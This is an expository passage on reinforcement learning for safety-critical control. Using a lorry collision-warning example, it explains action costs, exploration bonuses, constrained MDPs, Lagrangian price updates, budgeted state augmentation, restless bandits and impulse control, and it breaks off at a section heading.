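# Action costs in reinforcement learning for safety-critical control

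## Acting, waiting and exploring in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for making decisions in sequence. A program, called the agent, acts on its surroundings, receives a number called the reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. For example, a collision warning system in a lorry might use a sensor to measure the gap to the vehicle ahead and decide once a second whether to sound a warning or stay silent. It makes 28,800 such decisions in an eight-hour shift, and staying silent is nearly always right. A designer can train the system to give warnings by penalising collisions in the reward, but it is harder to train it to stay silent when no warning is needed. One way is to penalise each warning or limit the number of warnings.

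### The decision problem

The standard mathematical model of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states (for the lorry, clear gap, closing gap and collision), a set of actions (warn or stay silent), transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$ for reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward $R(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight.

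"Markov" refers to the assumption that the current state and action contain everything relevant to what happens next. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists poor state design as one of the things that violate this assumption. For example, a state that recorded the lorry's gap but not its closing speed would violate it, because whether thirty metres is enough depends on the closing speed.

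A policy, written $\pi$, is the agent's rule for choosing: it gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the discounted sum of rewards from some moment on,

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) interprets discounting by a factor of $\gamma$ as a $1-\gamma$ chance that the interaction ends at each step. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and one decision a second, the lorry's system therefore has a planning horizon of about ten seconds.

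Two functions measure how good a situation is. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under policy $\pi$. The action-value function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return when the agent first takes action $a$ and follows $\pi$ afterwards. For the best possible policy, which a star marks, the action values satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')$$

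The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the states it leads to, assuming the agent acts optimally afterwards. The value of a state is the value of its best action, $V^*(s) = \max_a Q^*(s,a)$, and an optimal policy takes that action.

Some invented numbers make this concrete. Suppose a collision costs 100 points and ends the episode (one run of the task from start to finish), and nothing else earns or costs anything. From a clear gap, the gap starts to close in the next second with probability 0.05, whatever the system does. From a closing gap, silence leads to a collision with probability 0.10 and a warning with probability 0.02; otherwise the gap clears. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the Bellman equation gives these action values:

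| State | Stay silent | Warn |
|---|---|---|
| Clear gap | −0.85 | −0.85 |
| Closing gap | −10.69 | −2.75 |

The bottom row is what anyone would expect. The top row, a dead heat, is where the trouble with free actions starts.

### Planning and learning

Computing that table required the transition probabilities. When a designer has them, the task is planning, and the usual method is dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by combining solutions to smaller ones. One variant, value iteration, starts with a guess of zero for every state, updates each state using the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, and repeats. For the lorry, the first sweep gives the closing gap a value of −2. The second carries some of that back to the clear gap, which drops to −0.09. With further sweeps, the values settle at −2.75 for the closing gap and −0.85 for the clear gap. Murphy notes that every sweep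 multiplies the largest remaining error by at most $\gamma$. If the episode has a fixed length, one pass is enough. As *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out, the program assigns zero to everything after the last step and works backwards to the first. Engineers have used dynamic programming to build real warning systems, including the aircraft system that Katz, Moss and colleagues describe in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025).

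Without the probabilities, the agent has to learn from experience. Q-learning, a common method, keeps a running estimate of each action value and nudges it after every step:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

The term in brackets is the difference between what the agent just experienced and what it had estimated, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets how far one experience moves the estimate. Over many steps, the updates average over the samples, so the agent can learn without knowing the probabilities. When there are too many states for a table, a neural network can replace it.

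Learning from experience is hazardous in safety-critical control. To learn that staying silent in a closing gap has a value of −10.69, the agent must repeatedly stay silent in closing gaps, and some of those trials end in collisions. Training in a simulator avoids real collisions, but it requires someone to write the model that the agent could otherwise do without.

The distinction also matters when interpreting evidence. An exact planner returns the best policy for the reward and model it was given, so bad behaviour points to a fault in one of them. A learned policy may also behave badly because training never found the best policy. Researchers have to rule this out before attributing a learning agent's behaviour, good or bad, to the reward.

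### Doing nothing as an action

Silence in the lorry is an example of the null action, which is the choice to do nothing at a time step and let the system evolve by itself. Any other action is an intervention. An agent in an MDP must select an action at every step, so *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adds a default "no-action" wherever a task would otherwise leave the agent without options. It notes that this is useful in time-critical tasks because the agent can then weigh the effects of inaction like those of any other choice.

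How easily an agent learns to use the null action depends on how the designer represents it. In the lorry, it is one of two options. For a motor or a steering wheel, where actions are real numbers, the null action is the single value zero among infinitely many, and a policy that draws its actions from a bell curve will almost never draw exactly zero. *Timing is Everything* (Mguni, Sootla and colleagues, 2022) argues that a standard agent can learn to output zero only through a computationally demanding search over the whole action set at every state. Another design uses a separate component to decide whether to act. The agents in *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020) had a small "no-op" network that either passed on or vetoed the movement or utterance that the rest of the agent produced at each step.

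None of this gives the agent a reason to prefer doing nothing. On a clear road the lorry's two actions have identical values, so an optimal policy may warn always, never or at random. In training the values are noisy estimates, so chance determines which action the agent favours. The problem is worse if warning has even a tiny benefit. If a warning on a clear road makes the driver slightly more attentive, and reduces the probability that the gap starts to close from 5% to 4.9%, warning is better than silence by about 0.0017 points on a scale where a collision has a penalty of 100. That difference is enough to make the optimal policy warn in every second of the shift.

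That is a correct solution to the problem as posed. The reward counts only collisions, so it doesn't distinguish between a driver who gets no warnings and one who gets 28,800. A richer model could give the agent a reason to stay silent without changing the reward. If the model included drivers who stop listening after too many warnings, needless warnings would lead to later collisions and so have lower value. But somebody would have to know how fast drivers stop listening. Without that knowledge, the preference for silence has to come from the reward or from a restriction on what the agent may do.

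### Why agents explore

An agent that learns by trial and error sometimes has to try actions that look bad. If the first warning in a closing gap happens to come just before a collision, the estimated value of warning falls sharply. An agent that always takes the best-looking action may then keep staying silent and never collect the evidence that would correct the mistake. Balancing the need to try other actions against the benefit of taking the best-looking one is called the exploration–exploitation trade-off. The simplest approach is the ε-greedy rule, under which the agent picks an action at random with probability ε and otherwise picks the one with the highest estimate. With two actions and ε = 0.1, the lorry's system would pick the action with the lower estimate in one second out of twenty on average, or 180 times an hour.

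*A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls such random exploration "undirected" and contrasts it with directed methods, which steer the agent towards actions it has seldom taken or expects to learn from. Random exploration works worst where rewards are rare. In *VIME*, Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016) rewarded agents controlling simulated machines only for completing a task, such as driving a car out of a valley. Agents that explored by adding random noise to their controls almost never reached the goal.

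Directed methods commonly work by adding an exploration bonus to the reward:

$$r^{\text{total}} = r^{\text{task}} + \beta\, b(s,a,s')$$

Here $r^{\text{task}}$ is the task reward, which expresses what the designer wants done, $b$ measures how novel or surprising the experience was, and $\beta$ sets the weight given to $b$. The main families of methods differ in how they define $b$.

Count-based bonuses give more reward for states or actions that the agent has encountered less often, typically in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$ after $N$ visits. Prediction-error bonuses, also called surprise bonuses, reward outcomes that the agent's model predicted badly. Information-gain bonuses reward experiences that change the agent's beliefs about how the environment works.

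Exploration bonuses can have a large effect. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) extended visit counts to video-game images, which almost never repeat exactly, by estimating how familiar each image was. With $\beta = 0.05$, the bonus was 0.5 for something wholly new, about 0.05 after one visit and 0.005 after a hundred. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which most earlier agents had scored close to zero, the agent learned to get through 15 of the first level's 24 rooms within 50 million frames. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) used a bonus based on prediction error, and its best agent often found 22 of the rooms.

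Bonuses have a well-known weakness, the "noisy TV" problem. A screen of random static stays unpredictable however long the agent watches, so a surprise bonus keeps rewarding the agent for watching it. Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, tested this on gridworld tasks by adding random distractions that depended on the agent's actions, so the agent could generate surprise simply by acting. With most of the bonuses they compared, success fell to near zero. The bonuses that still worked rewarded disagreement among an ensemble of separately trained predictors. This disagreement fades once every predictor has learned that the static is random.

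Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) give theoretical support for this in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* They imagine a machine whose alarm will ring once, after an unknown delay, or never. At startup, the agent can either inspect the machine to learn whether the alarm will ever ring, or keep a display switched on that shows random digits and colours when it presses a button. The agent can learn nothing from the display because it already knows the random rule that produces them. They prove that a standard surprise bonus makes skipping the inspection optimal, as does a count-based bonus over 64 steps or more. Information gain does better, but only under certain conditions. It rewards every real improvement in what the agent finds out if it is summed without discounting, the number of possible worlds is finite, and the agent rules none of them out in advance.

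A bonus can also distort the task. *Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that novelty bonuses added to the reward can bias behaviour and lead to suboptimal policies. Murphy gives the example of a football-playing agent that earns a small bonus for touching the ball and may learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. Anything a designer adds to the task reward, including an action cost, carries this risk.

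### Two ways to be wrong

A control task is safety-critical when a wrong decision can injure or kill people, or seriously damage equipment or surroundings. The agent can err by acting unnecessarily or by failing to act when it should. In a warning system, the first error is a nuisance alert, issued when no harm would have occurred without it. The second is a missed alert, where the warning comes too late or not at all and harm occurs.

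A missed alert may end in a death, while a single nuisance alert does little damage. But Katz and colleagues point out that nuisance alerts may distract pilots and erode their trust in the system's advice, so they can also make later, important warnings less effective.

When harm is rare and severe, even an optimal policy will issue more nuisance alerts than useful ones. In the lorry example, if the system stays silent while the gap is closing, a collision follows one time in ten. Nine out of ten warnings in that state are therefore nuisance alerts by definition, but each is still worth issuing because it lowers the probability of a 100-point loss by 0.08. Waiting for a surer sign of danger reduces nuisance alerts but increases missed ones. Reducing both requires better information, for example from a sharper sensor or a better forecast of what the other vehicle will do.

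Missed alerts are also easier to count than nuisance alerts. A missed alert leaves a collision in the record. A nuisance alert and a life-saving alert both leave a warning, a driver who braked, and no collision. Telling them apart requires knowing what would have happened without the warning. An engineer can find this out in a simulator by rerunning the same encounter with the warning removed, but can't do that on the road.

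## Prices, caps and average limits on actions

A designer who wants the lorry's warning system to stay silent on a clear road can penalise it for each warning, cap the number of warnings in a shift, or limit the average number over many shifts. These methods can produce the same number of warnings on an ordinary shift, but they produce different numbers on an unusually dangerous one. Each also requires the designer to know something different in advance.

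### Definitions

Let $c(s,a)$ be the amount that action $a$ uses in state $s$. In the simplest case it is 0 for the null action and 1 for any intervention, but it could also measure fuel or battery charge.

A price, or action cost, changes the reward. The agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(r(s_t,a_t) - \lambda\, c(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big]$$

where $\lambda$ is the price per unit. Nothing limits the number of interventions, but an optimal agent makes only those that are worth more than they cost.

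An action budget leaves the reward alone and forbids any episode whose total exceeds a cap $B$:

$$\sum_t c(s_t,a_t) \le B \quad \text{in every episode}$$

An average limit applies to the expected total, so single episodes may exceed it:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d$$

An MDP with a limit of this kind is a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), the standard model in research on safe reinforcement learning.

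If the limit applies to a discounted total, an agent could meet it by staying silent early and warning constantly later. With $\gamma = 0.9$, for example, a warning at step 50 counts as only 0.005 of a warning. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) defines the limit with discounting but uses undiscounted episode totals in its experiments. For tasks that never end, a designer can limit the long-run average per step. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) points out that a limit on discounted cost does not necessarily enforce a limit on the long-run average.

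In the lorry example, putting a price on warnings solves the problem of free actions. A price of 0.01 points per warning breaks the tie on a clear road in favour of silence, and it outweighs the 0.0017-point benefit of a slightly more attentive driver. In a closing gap, solving the Bellman equation with the price included shows that warning remains the better action until the price reaches about 7.70. Above that, the system stays silent, and the chance that a closing gap leads to a collision rises from 2% to 10%. Any price between 0.01 and 7 therefore gives the same policy, which is to warn in a closing gap and stay silent on a clear road. The range is this wide because the lorry's two states are so different, and the exact price matters more when danger comes in degrees.

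### Charging for danger instead

The 100-point penalty for a collision is a safety cost. It depends on where the system ends up, whereas an action cost depends on what the agent did. A larger safety cost makes warnings more attractive, and a larger action cost makes them less so. If the reward contains nothing else, only the ratio of the two costs matters.

Researchers have worked out how large a safety cost must be for an optimal agent to avoid danger whatever the task offers. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, considered systems without randomness, in which an agent that makes a fatal mistake reaches an unsafe state within $H$ steps. It then stays there and loses $K$ points at every step. Before the losses start, it can collect at most the highest reward, $r_{\max}$, for $H$ steps. An agent that stays safe gets at least the lowest reward,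 $r_{\min}$, forever. Comparing the two totals shows that safe actions always have higher values if

$$K > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}} - r_{\max}$$

With rewards between 0 and 1, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $H = 10$, the loss must exceed 0.106 per step, or a discounted total of about 10.6. If a disaster can take 100 steps to occur, the required total rises to about 173, because discounting shrinks distant losses.

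Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, allowed for randomness. They define a safe policy as one that minimises the probability of ending in an unsafe state, and they aim to achieve this through the reward alone, without constraints. In their simplest example, every step costs 1 point, the safe route to the end takes two steps and the dangerous route takes one. An agent that loses only 1 point for entering the dangerous state goes there on purpose, since that is the cheapest way to finish. The penalty has to exceed 2. In general, their bound on the reward for entering an unsafe state is

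$$\bar{R} = \min\Big\{R_{\min},\ (R_{\min} - R_{\max})\,\frac{D}{C}\Big\}$$

The diameter $D$ is the longest expected time to finish an episode, over all states and all policies that eventually finish. The controllability $C$ measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of a safe ending. It is 1 in a fully predictable task and falls towards 0 as outcomes depend more on chance. With step rewards between −1 and 0, $D = 10$ and $C = 0.5$, the penalty must exceed 20 points.

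Both quantities depend on every possible policy, so they are hard to measure. Nangue Tasse and colleagues have the agent approximate the penalty during training from the gap between the highest and lowest values it has estimated so far. Simply choosing an enormous penalty can slow learning, as larger penalties did in their test on a small grid with a lava square.

These bounds don't address needless alerts, and can lead to more of them. If warnings make the lorry's driver even slightly more attentive, the policy that minimises the probability of a collision is to warn constantly. A safety cost large enough to guarantee that policy, whatever else is in the reward, would override any action cost. A designer who wants fewer warnings has to accept some trade-off between warnings and risk, and can set it with prices, caps or average limits.

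### A hundred steps

A slightly richer example shows how they differ. Suppose an episode has 100 steps and that an alert affects only the step at which the agent issues it. In 5 dangerous steps an alert saves 10 points, in 15 middling steps it saves 2, and in the other 80 it saves 0.1. The agent can tell which kind of step it is in. At a given price, it alerts wherever the saving is greater:

| Price per alert | Alerts | Points saved, before paying the price |
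|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 100 | 88 |
| Between 0.1 and 2 | 20 | 80 |
| Between 2 and 10 | 5 | 50 |
| Above 10 | 0 | 0 |

At a price of 1, the agent issues 20 alerts. The 80 alerts it leaves out would have saved only 8 points between them.

Suppose the designer limits the agent to an average of 10 alerts. The best policy uses 5 on the dangerous steps and 5 on the 15 middling ones, which saves 60 points. The corresponding price is 2, because one more permitted alert would save 2 more points. But a price of 2 doesn't guarantee 10 alerts. At that price, alerting and not alerting are equally good at a middling step, so any number of alerts from 5 to 20 is optimal. A slightly higher price makes 5 optimal, and a slightly lower one makes 20 optimal. To average 10, the agent has to alert at each middling step with probability 1/3.

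Optimal policies for CMDPs generally choose some actions at random, whereas an ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that does not. *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Bastani and colleagues, 2021) sets out the standard formulation, in which the designer chooses how often the agent takes each action in each state. Total reward and total cost are both linear in those frequencies, so the task becomes a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve routinely. The best solution often has the agent take an action on only some of its visits to a state.

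If the agent makes each of the 15 random choices independently, the number of alerts varies between runs. It exceeds 10 in about 38% of them and reaches 14 or more in about 3%. The policy still meets the limit exactly, since the average is 10. Whether this matters depends on the reason for the limit. A driver's patience may well depend on the average over weeks, but a battery that holds enough charge for ten transmissions can't supply an eleventh, even if the agent made only a few the day before.

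### A fixed price or a stated limit

A designer who wants ten alerts could set a price per alert, train the agent, count the alerts, then adjust the price and retrain. Designers of aircraft collision avoidance systems tune their alert costs in simulation in much this way. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue against this approach in deep learning wherever a requirement is non-negotiable. One reason they give is that a price sets only the trade-off between goals, so the designer has to train the model to find out whether it meets the requirement. In one of their examples, searching for the penalty that would remove half of a neural network's connections took seven training runs.

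A price that works for one task is also a poor guide to the right price for the next. Stooke and colleagues note that multiplying all rewards by ten multiplies the correct price by ten. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested fixed prices from 0.3 to 1,000 in five simulated tasks to find the highest price that kept the return above 75% of what it was without a price. That price was 1 in one task, 10 in two and 30 in two.

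A fixed penalty also cannot always produce the best solution within a limit. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of minimising $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$, subject to a limit on $\sin x$. With any fixed penalty on $\sin x$, the solution is at one end of the range, where it either breaks the limit or uses none of the allowance, although the right answer lies in between. The table of prices has the same kind of gap between 20 alerts and 5. Randomising can fill this gap in a CMDP, but it may not work with neural networks, whose training problems are rarely so well behaved.

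Their last argument is about accountability. Anyone can check a stated limit of ten alerts, and raising it to fifteen is a visible decision. Lowering a price from 2 to 1.9 has a similar effect but can pass for routine tuning. They accept that penalties suit soft preferences, and that a model may meet a limit in training but break it on new data.

For alerts, though, a price has a safety advantage because the number of alerts rises with the need for them. Suppose one run contains 15 dangerous steps instead of 5. At a price of 1, the agent alerts at all 15. Under a cap of 10, it has to stay silent at 5 or more of them and loses at least 50 points. An agent trained under an average limit also alerts at all 15, because training has fixed its policy, and it overshoots the limit. A hard cap is therefore the most likely of the three to suppress a needed alert.

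### Making the remaining budget part of the state

An agent that sees only the current step can't ration a capped supply of actions well. Suppose a device blocks every alert after the tenth, the agent follows the one-in-three rule, and the five dangerous steps come last. In 38% of runs, the agent uses more than five alerts on middling steps, so at least one dangerous step passes without an alert. The average saving falls from 60 points to about 53.

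The remedy is to give the agent a count of what is left. If $b$ is the number of remaining alerts, the pair $(s,b)$ can serve as the state:

$$V(s,b) = \max\big\{\, r(s,\text{wait}) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V(s',b)],\ \ r(s,\text{alert}) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V(s',b-1)] \,\big\}$$

The agent can alert only when $b \ge 1$, where $b$ is the number of alerts left. With $b$ included in the state, the problem is an ordinary unconstrained MDP, so dynamic programming and Q-learning both apply. The implicit price of using an alert now is $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s',b) - V(s',b-1)]$, the value of still having it later, which changes with the time and the number of alerts left. For example, suppose there is no discounting and each step is dangerous with probability 5%, middling with probability 15% and otherwise nearly harmless. An agent with one alert left should use it at any dangerous step, at a middling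 step only if no more than two steps remain afterwards, and at a nearly harmless step only if it is the last.

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, turned this idea into a general method. Their software wraps around a simulated environment and adds the remaining budget $z$ to the state, so that almost any learning algorithm can use it. The budget starts at $d$ and shrinks with each cost $\ell$:

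$$z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - \ell(s_t,a_t)}{\gamma_\ell}, \qquad z_0 = d$$

When the cost's discount factor $\gamma_\ell$ is 1, as in their experiments, each step's cost is simply subtracted from the remaining budget $z$. Their agent minimises a task cost, which the wrapper replaces with a large number $n$ at every step once the budget is overspent ($z < 0$). Ideally $n$ would be infinite. They proved that the Bellman equation holds for every finite $n$, and that the optimal values approach those of the infinite penalty as $n$ grows. With an infinite penalty, any optimal policy whose expected cost is finite stays within the budget with probability one.

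A finite $n$ makes the cap slightly flexible, because the agent will exceed it when doing so avoids a greater loss. In practice, $n$ can also be too large. On a simulated double pendulum with a budget of 40, raising $n$ from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes with excessive costs. Values of 10,000 and 100,000 reversed some of that reduction, though the differences were small. Sootla and colleagues attribute this to numerical problems, since ordinary task costs lay between 0 and 1.

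They needed a penalty because their costs came from positions the pendulum reached, which the agent could control only indirectly. With alerts, the designer can remove the alert action when the count reaches zero. That makes the cap exact and removes the need to choose $n$, but it rules out an eleventh alert in an emergency. Mguni, Sootla and colleagues use a state that tracks the remaining budget in the budgeted version of LICRA, their method for learning when to act.

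In the pendulum experiments, two standard methods for average limits met the limit overall by incurring low costs from some starting positions and high costs from others. When Sootla and colleagues kept the penalty but hid the remaining budget from their own agent, it left much of the budget unused and did worse at the task. An agent that could see the budget could also work under different budgets without retraining. On harder robot navigation tasks, the agent still exceeded the limit in a few episodes and did badly at the task in a few others. The method also doesn't prevent the agent from exceeding the budget during training, while it is still learning from the penalty.

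Yu and colleagues adapted the idea to average limits in tasks that never end. They add the accumulated violation to the state and penalise each increase in it. The penalty per unit grows with the violation up to a fixed maximum, so single violations remain possible. After $T$ steps, the accumulated violation and the reward lost through learning both grow roughly as $\sqrt{T}$, with high probability. Up to constant and logarithmic factors, the average violation per step would be around 0.001 after a million steps. They describe their method as the first computationally efficient one with such a guarantee under their fairly weak assumptions. The method applies only to problems small enough to store in a table.

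### Finding the price automatically

A designer who states an average limit of ten alerts still needs the price of 2, because most learning algorithms maximise a single reward. Lagrangian methods search for it during training. With $J(\pi)$ for the expected reward and $J_C(\pi)$ for the expected cost, the Lagrangian is

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big)$$

The agent improves its policy at the current price $\lambda$, which is the Lagrange multiplier. The algorithm then raises the price if the policy costs too much and lowers it if the policy costs less than the limit:

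$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\big)$$

OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, a documentation page for a safe reinforcement learning library, warns that results are sensitive to the initial Lagrange multiplier and the step size $\eta$. If either is too large, the agent may earn little reward, and if they are too small, it may break the limit.

In the 100-step example, the price never settles. Suppose it starts at zero, $\eta$ is 0.03 and the agent finds the best policy after every price change. The agent first issues 100 alerts, which raises the price to 2.70. It then issues 5 alerts per round, and the price falls by 0.15 each round until it reaches 1.95. The agent then issues 20 alerts, and the price rises to 2.25. From then on, the agent repeats a cycle of 5, 5 and 20 alerts. The average over the cycle is 10, but training never produces a policy that issues 10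 alerts.

Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that the usual guarantees for Lagrangian methods cover a mixture of all the policies from training, from which the user draws one at random. In the example, the user would have a one-in-three chance of drawing the policy that alerts 20 times. Storing every policy also takes a lot of memory, so in practice people use the last one, which the guarantees don't cover.

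Their solution adds a small bonus for randomness, or entropy, in the policy, so that the number of alerts changes smoothly with the price. With an entropy weight of 0.1, a price of about 2.07 makes the agent alert at one middling step in three, and the search can settle on that price. They proved that the final policy of their simplest practical version comes within an error $\epsilon$ of the best reward and of the limit, after computation that grows roughly as $1/\epsilon^{3.5}$. Halving the error therefore multiplies the bound by about 11. They list an earlier bound, under comparable assumptions, that grew as $1/\epsilon^{10}$, so halving the error would multiply it by about 1,000.

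*Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026), by the same four researchers, instead adds a penalty on the square of the violation. In robot simulations with neural networks, the method performed about as well as established ones. The proofs in both papers cover only tables and relatively simple policies. They also concern expected cost, so a final policy that averages exactly ten alerts can still exceed ten in 38% of runs.

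Other researchers treat the oscillation as a problem in control engineering. Stooke and colleagues observed that the standard update works like an integral controller, which responds to the sum of past errors. Such a controller reacts late and then overshoots, because the sum stays high after the error has gone. They added a term proportional to the current error and another for how fast the cost is rising:

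$$\lambda = \max\big(0,\ K_P\,\Delta + K_I \textstyle\sum \Delta + K_D\,\partial\big)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the current excess over the limit, $\partial$ is the latest increase in cost (or zero if the cost fell), and the algorithm keeps the running sum from going below zero. The tests used Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots try to reach goals without touching hazards. With the standard method, a four-legged robot's cost repeatedly swung above the limit. The proportional term removed most of these swings while keeping rewards high. Raising $K_I$ alone also stopped the swings, but the price then jumped between extremes and the robot earned less reward.

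Ma and colleagues use a similar feedback rule in their method, CAP, but the weight they adjust isn't a price on actions. CAP plans with a learned model of the environment, which may underestimate costs in situations the agent has rarely seen. It therefore adds $\kappa\, u(s,a)$ to each predicted cost, where $u$ measures the model's uncertainty, and updates the weight after each episode:

$$\kappa \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \kappa + \alpha\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\big)$$

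They call this proportional-integral control, but under Stooke and colleagues' classification, the formula has only the integral part. A high $\kappa$ discourages anything unfamiliar, which may include waiting in an unusual state or sending a useful alert that the agent has seldom tried. They note that too large a weight can inhibit exploration and make training unstable.

Lagrangian methods remain the standard approach, and recent work still tries to stabilise them. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) reports that versions that reuse old experience still often oscillate. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) describes a more elaborate controller that includes the standard and PID updates as special cases and reduces oscillation further in simulation. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of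 Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues point out that automatic updates are popular but there is little empirical evidence about them. In an earlier benchmark, *GUARD* (2023), Lagrangian methods were generally the best at keeping costs down, but with robot arms they struggled to learn the task at all.

Most of this evidence comes from robots avoiding hazards, so the costs are safety costs. The same mathematics applies to counting alerts, which is easier in one respect because the exact cost of an alert is immediately available to the agent, whereas the agent has to learn from experience which movements lead to a hazard.

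### Sharing a budget among many processes

Sometimes one budget has to cover many processes. For example, a dispatcher may be watching 16 lorries but have time to call only 4 drivers a minute, or a health worker may have more patients than visits to offer. The standard model is the restless bandit, a collection of processes that each keep changing whether or not anyone acts on them. The total cost of the actions must stay within the budget at every step.

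Solving such a problem exactly is impractical. Sixteen patients who can each be in one of two conditions have 65,536 joint states. Killian and Shah (2021), in *Q-Learning Lagrange Policies for Multi-Action Restless Bandits*, use a price to break the problem up. The shared budget is the only thing that connects the patients, so replacing it with a common price $\lambda$ leaves a separate small problem for each one:

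$$Q(s,a,\lambda) = r(s) - \lambda\, c(a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q(s',a',\lambda)$$

For each process, such as a patient or a lorry, and each state it can be in, there is usually a price of acting, called the Whittle index, at which acting and waiting are equally good. In the lorry example, the index is about 7.70 for a closing gap and zero for a clear one. The dispatcher can rank the lorries by index and call the drivers of the top four. Under certain conditions, including indexability, this policy approaches the optimum as the number of processes grows. Indexability means that if waiting is best in a state at one price, it is also best there at any higher price.

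A Lagrange policy doesn't need that condition. It finds the single price that gives the tightest estimate of what the budget can achieve, then uses the action values at that price to pick the most valuable combination of actions within the budget. Killian and Shah developed Q-learning versions of both approaches for agents that don't know the transition probabilities and may have several actions with different costs.

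The first experiment tested what happens when an agent ignores the price during learning and considers the budget only when choosing actions. It used 16 processes, each earning 1 point per step in a good state and nothing in a bad one. Four needed action at every step to stay in the good state and rarely recovered once they left it. The other twelve tended to stay in the good state on their own, and any action easily restored them when they left. The budget was 4 or 8 units per step, and actions cost 0, 1 or 2.

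The agent trained without a price learned that acting made the biggest difference for the four demanding processes, so it used its budget on them. The same unit of budget would have achieved more on the other twelve, where one action could secure several good steps. This agent converged to a much worse policy than the agents trained with a price. It did better early in training, while it was still choosing many actions at random, than it did after converging. Misplacing the budget like this is possible when using it in one place now affects what the agent will need later. It can't happen in the 100-step example, because an alert there affects only a single step.

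Ignoring the price isn't always harmful. In a second experiment, Killian and Shah generated the transition probabilities, rewards and costs at random, and a planner that knew the probabilities did equally well with or without a price. In a third experiment, they estimated transition probabilities from the daily records of tuberculosis patients taking medication. Those records contained no interventions, so they simulated the effects of a health worker's actions.

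The Whittle indices were also hard to learn in the third experiment. Many patients' transition probabilities were close to 0 or 1, so the agent rarely encountered some states and had too little data about them. A tight budget causes a similar shortage for expensive actions, since the agent can seldom take them and learn what they do. To compensate, Killian and Shah stored past experiences and replayed the less-used ones more often.

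## Learning whether to act before learning what to do

The lorry's warning system has only two options, so deciding whether to act also determines what to do. An agent that controls a brake or a steering wheel must also decide how strongly to act. If every intervention carries a fixed cost regardless of its size, the agent's best policy takes a different form, and standard learning methods have trouble finding it.

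### Why a fixed cost creates a waiting region

Suppose the lorry can steer itself back towards the middle of its lane. If it has drifted by $x$ and does nothing, the penalty is $x^2$ points. A correction of size $a$ reduces the drift to $x-a$ but adds $a^2$ points for wear, so the total penalty is $(x-a)^2 + a^2$. Over one step, the best correction is $a = x/2$, which reduces the total penalty from $x^2$ to $x^2/2$. This is an improvement for any nonzero drift, so even a tiny drift is worth a tiny correction.

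If moving the wheel at all also adds a fixed cost of 1 point, a correction is worthwhile only when the drift exceeds about 1.41, because the best correction saves $x^2/2$ before the fixed cost. At that drift, the best correction is already 0.71, so the agent should never make a smaller one. Planning further ahead changes the threshold, because a correction also reduces the cost of later steps, but the agent should still wait in one region of states and act in another.

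Control theorists call such problems impulse control problems, and the standard examples come from finance, where an investor pays a fee for every trade. *A Two-fold Randomization Framework for Impulse Control Problems* (2025) describes the classical solution as "wait–then–intervene", in which the controller lets the system run until it reaches a boundary, then moves it to the best position in one jump.

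A standard agent with continuous actions almost never chooses exactly zero, so it incurs the fixed cost at practically every step. It doesn't learn to avoid the cost from experience, because every action it tries incurs the same extra point, and shrinking a correction from 0.1 to 0.001 doesn't change that. The fixed cost therefore gives the agent no reason to prefer one action over another. However, it does make each additional step less attractive, which gives the agent an incentive to crash if a crash ends the episode.

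### How LICRA works

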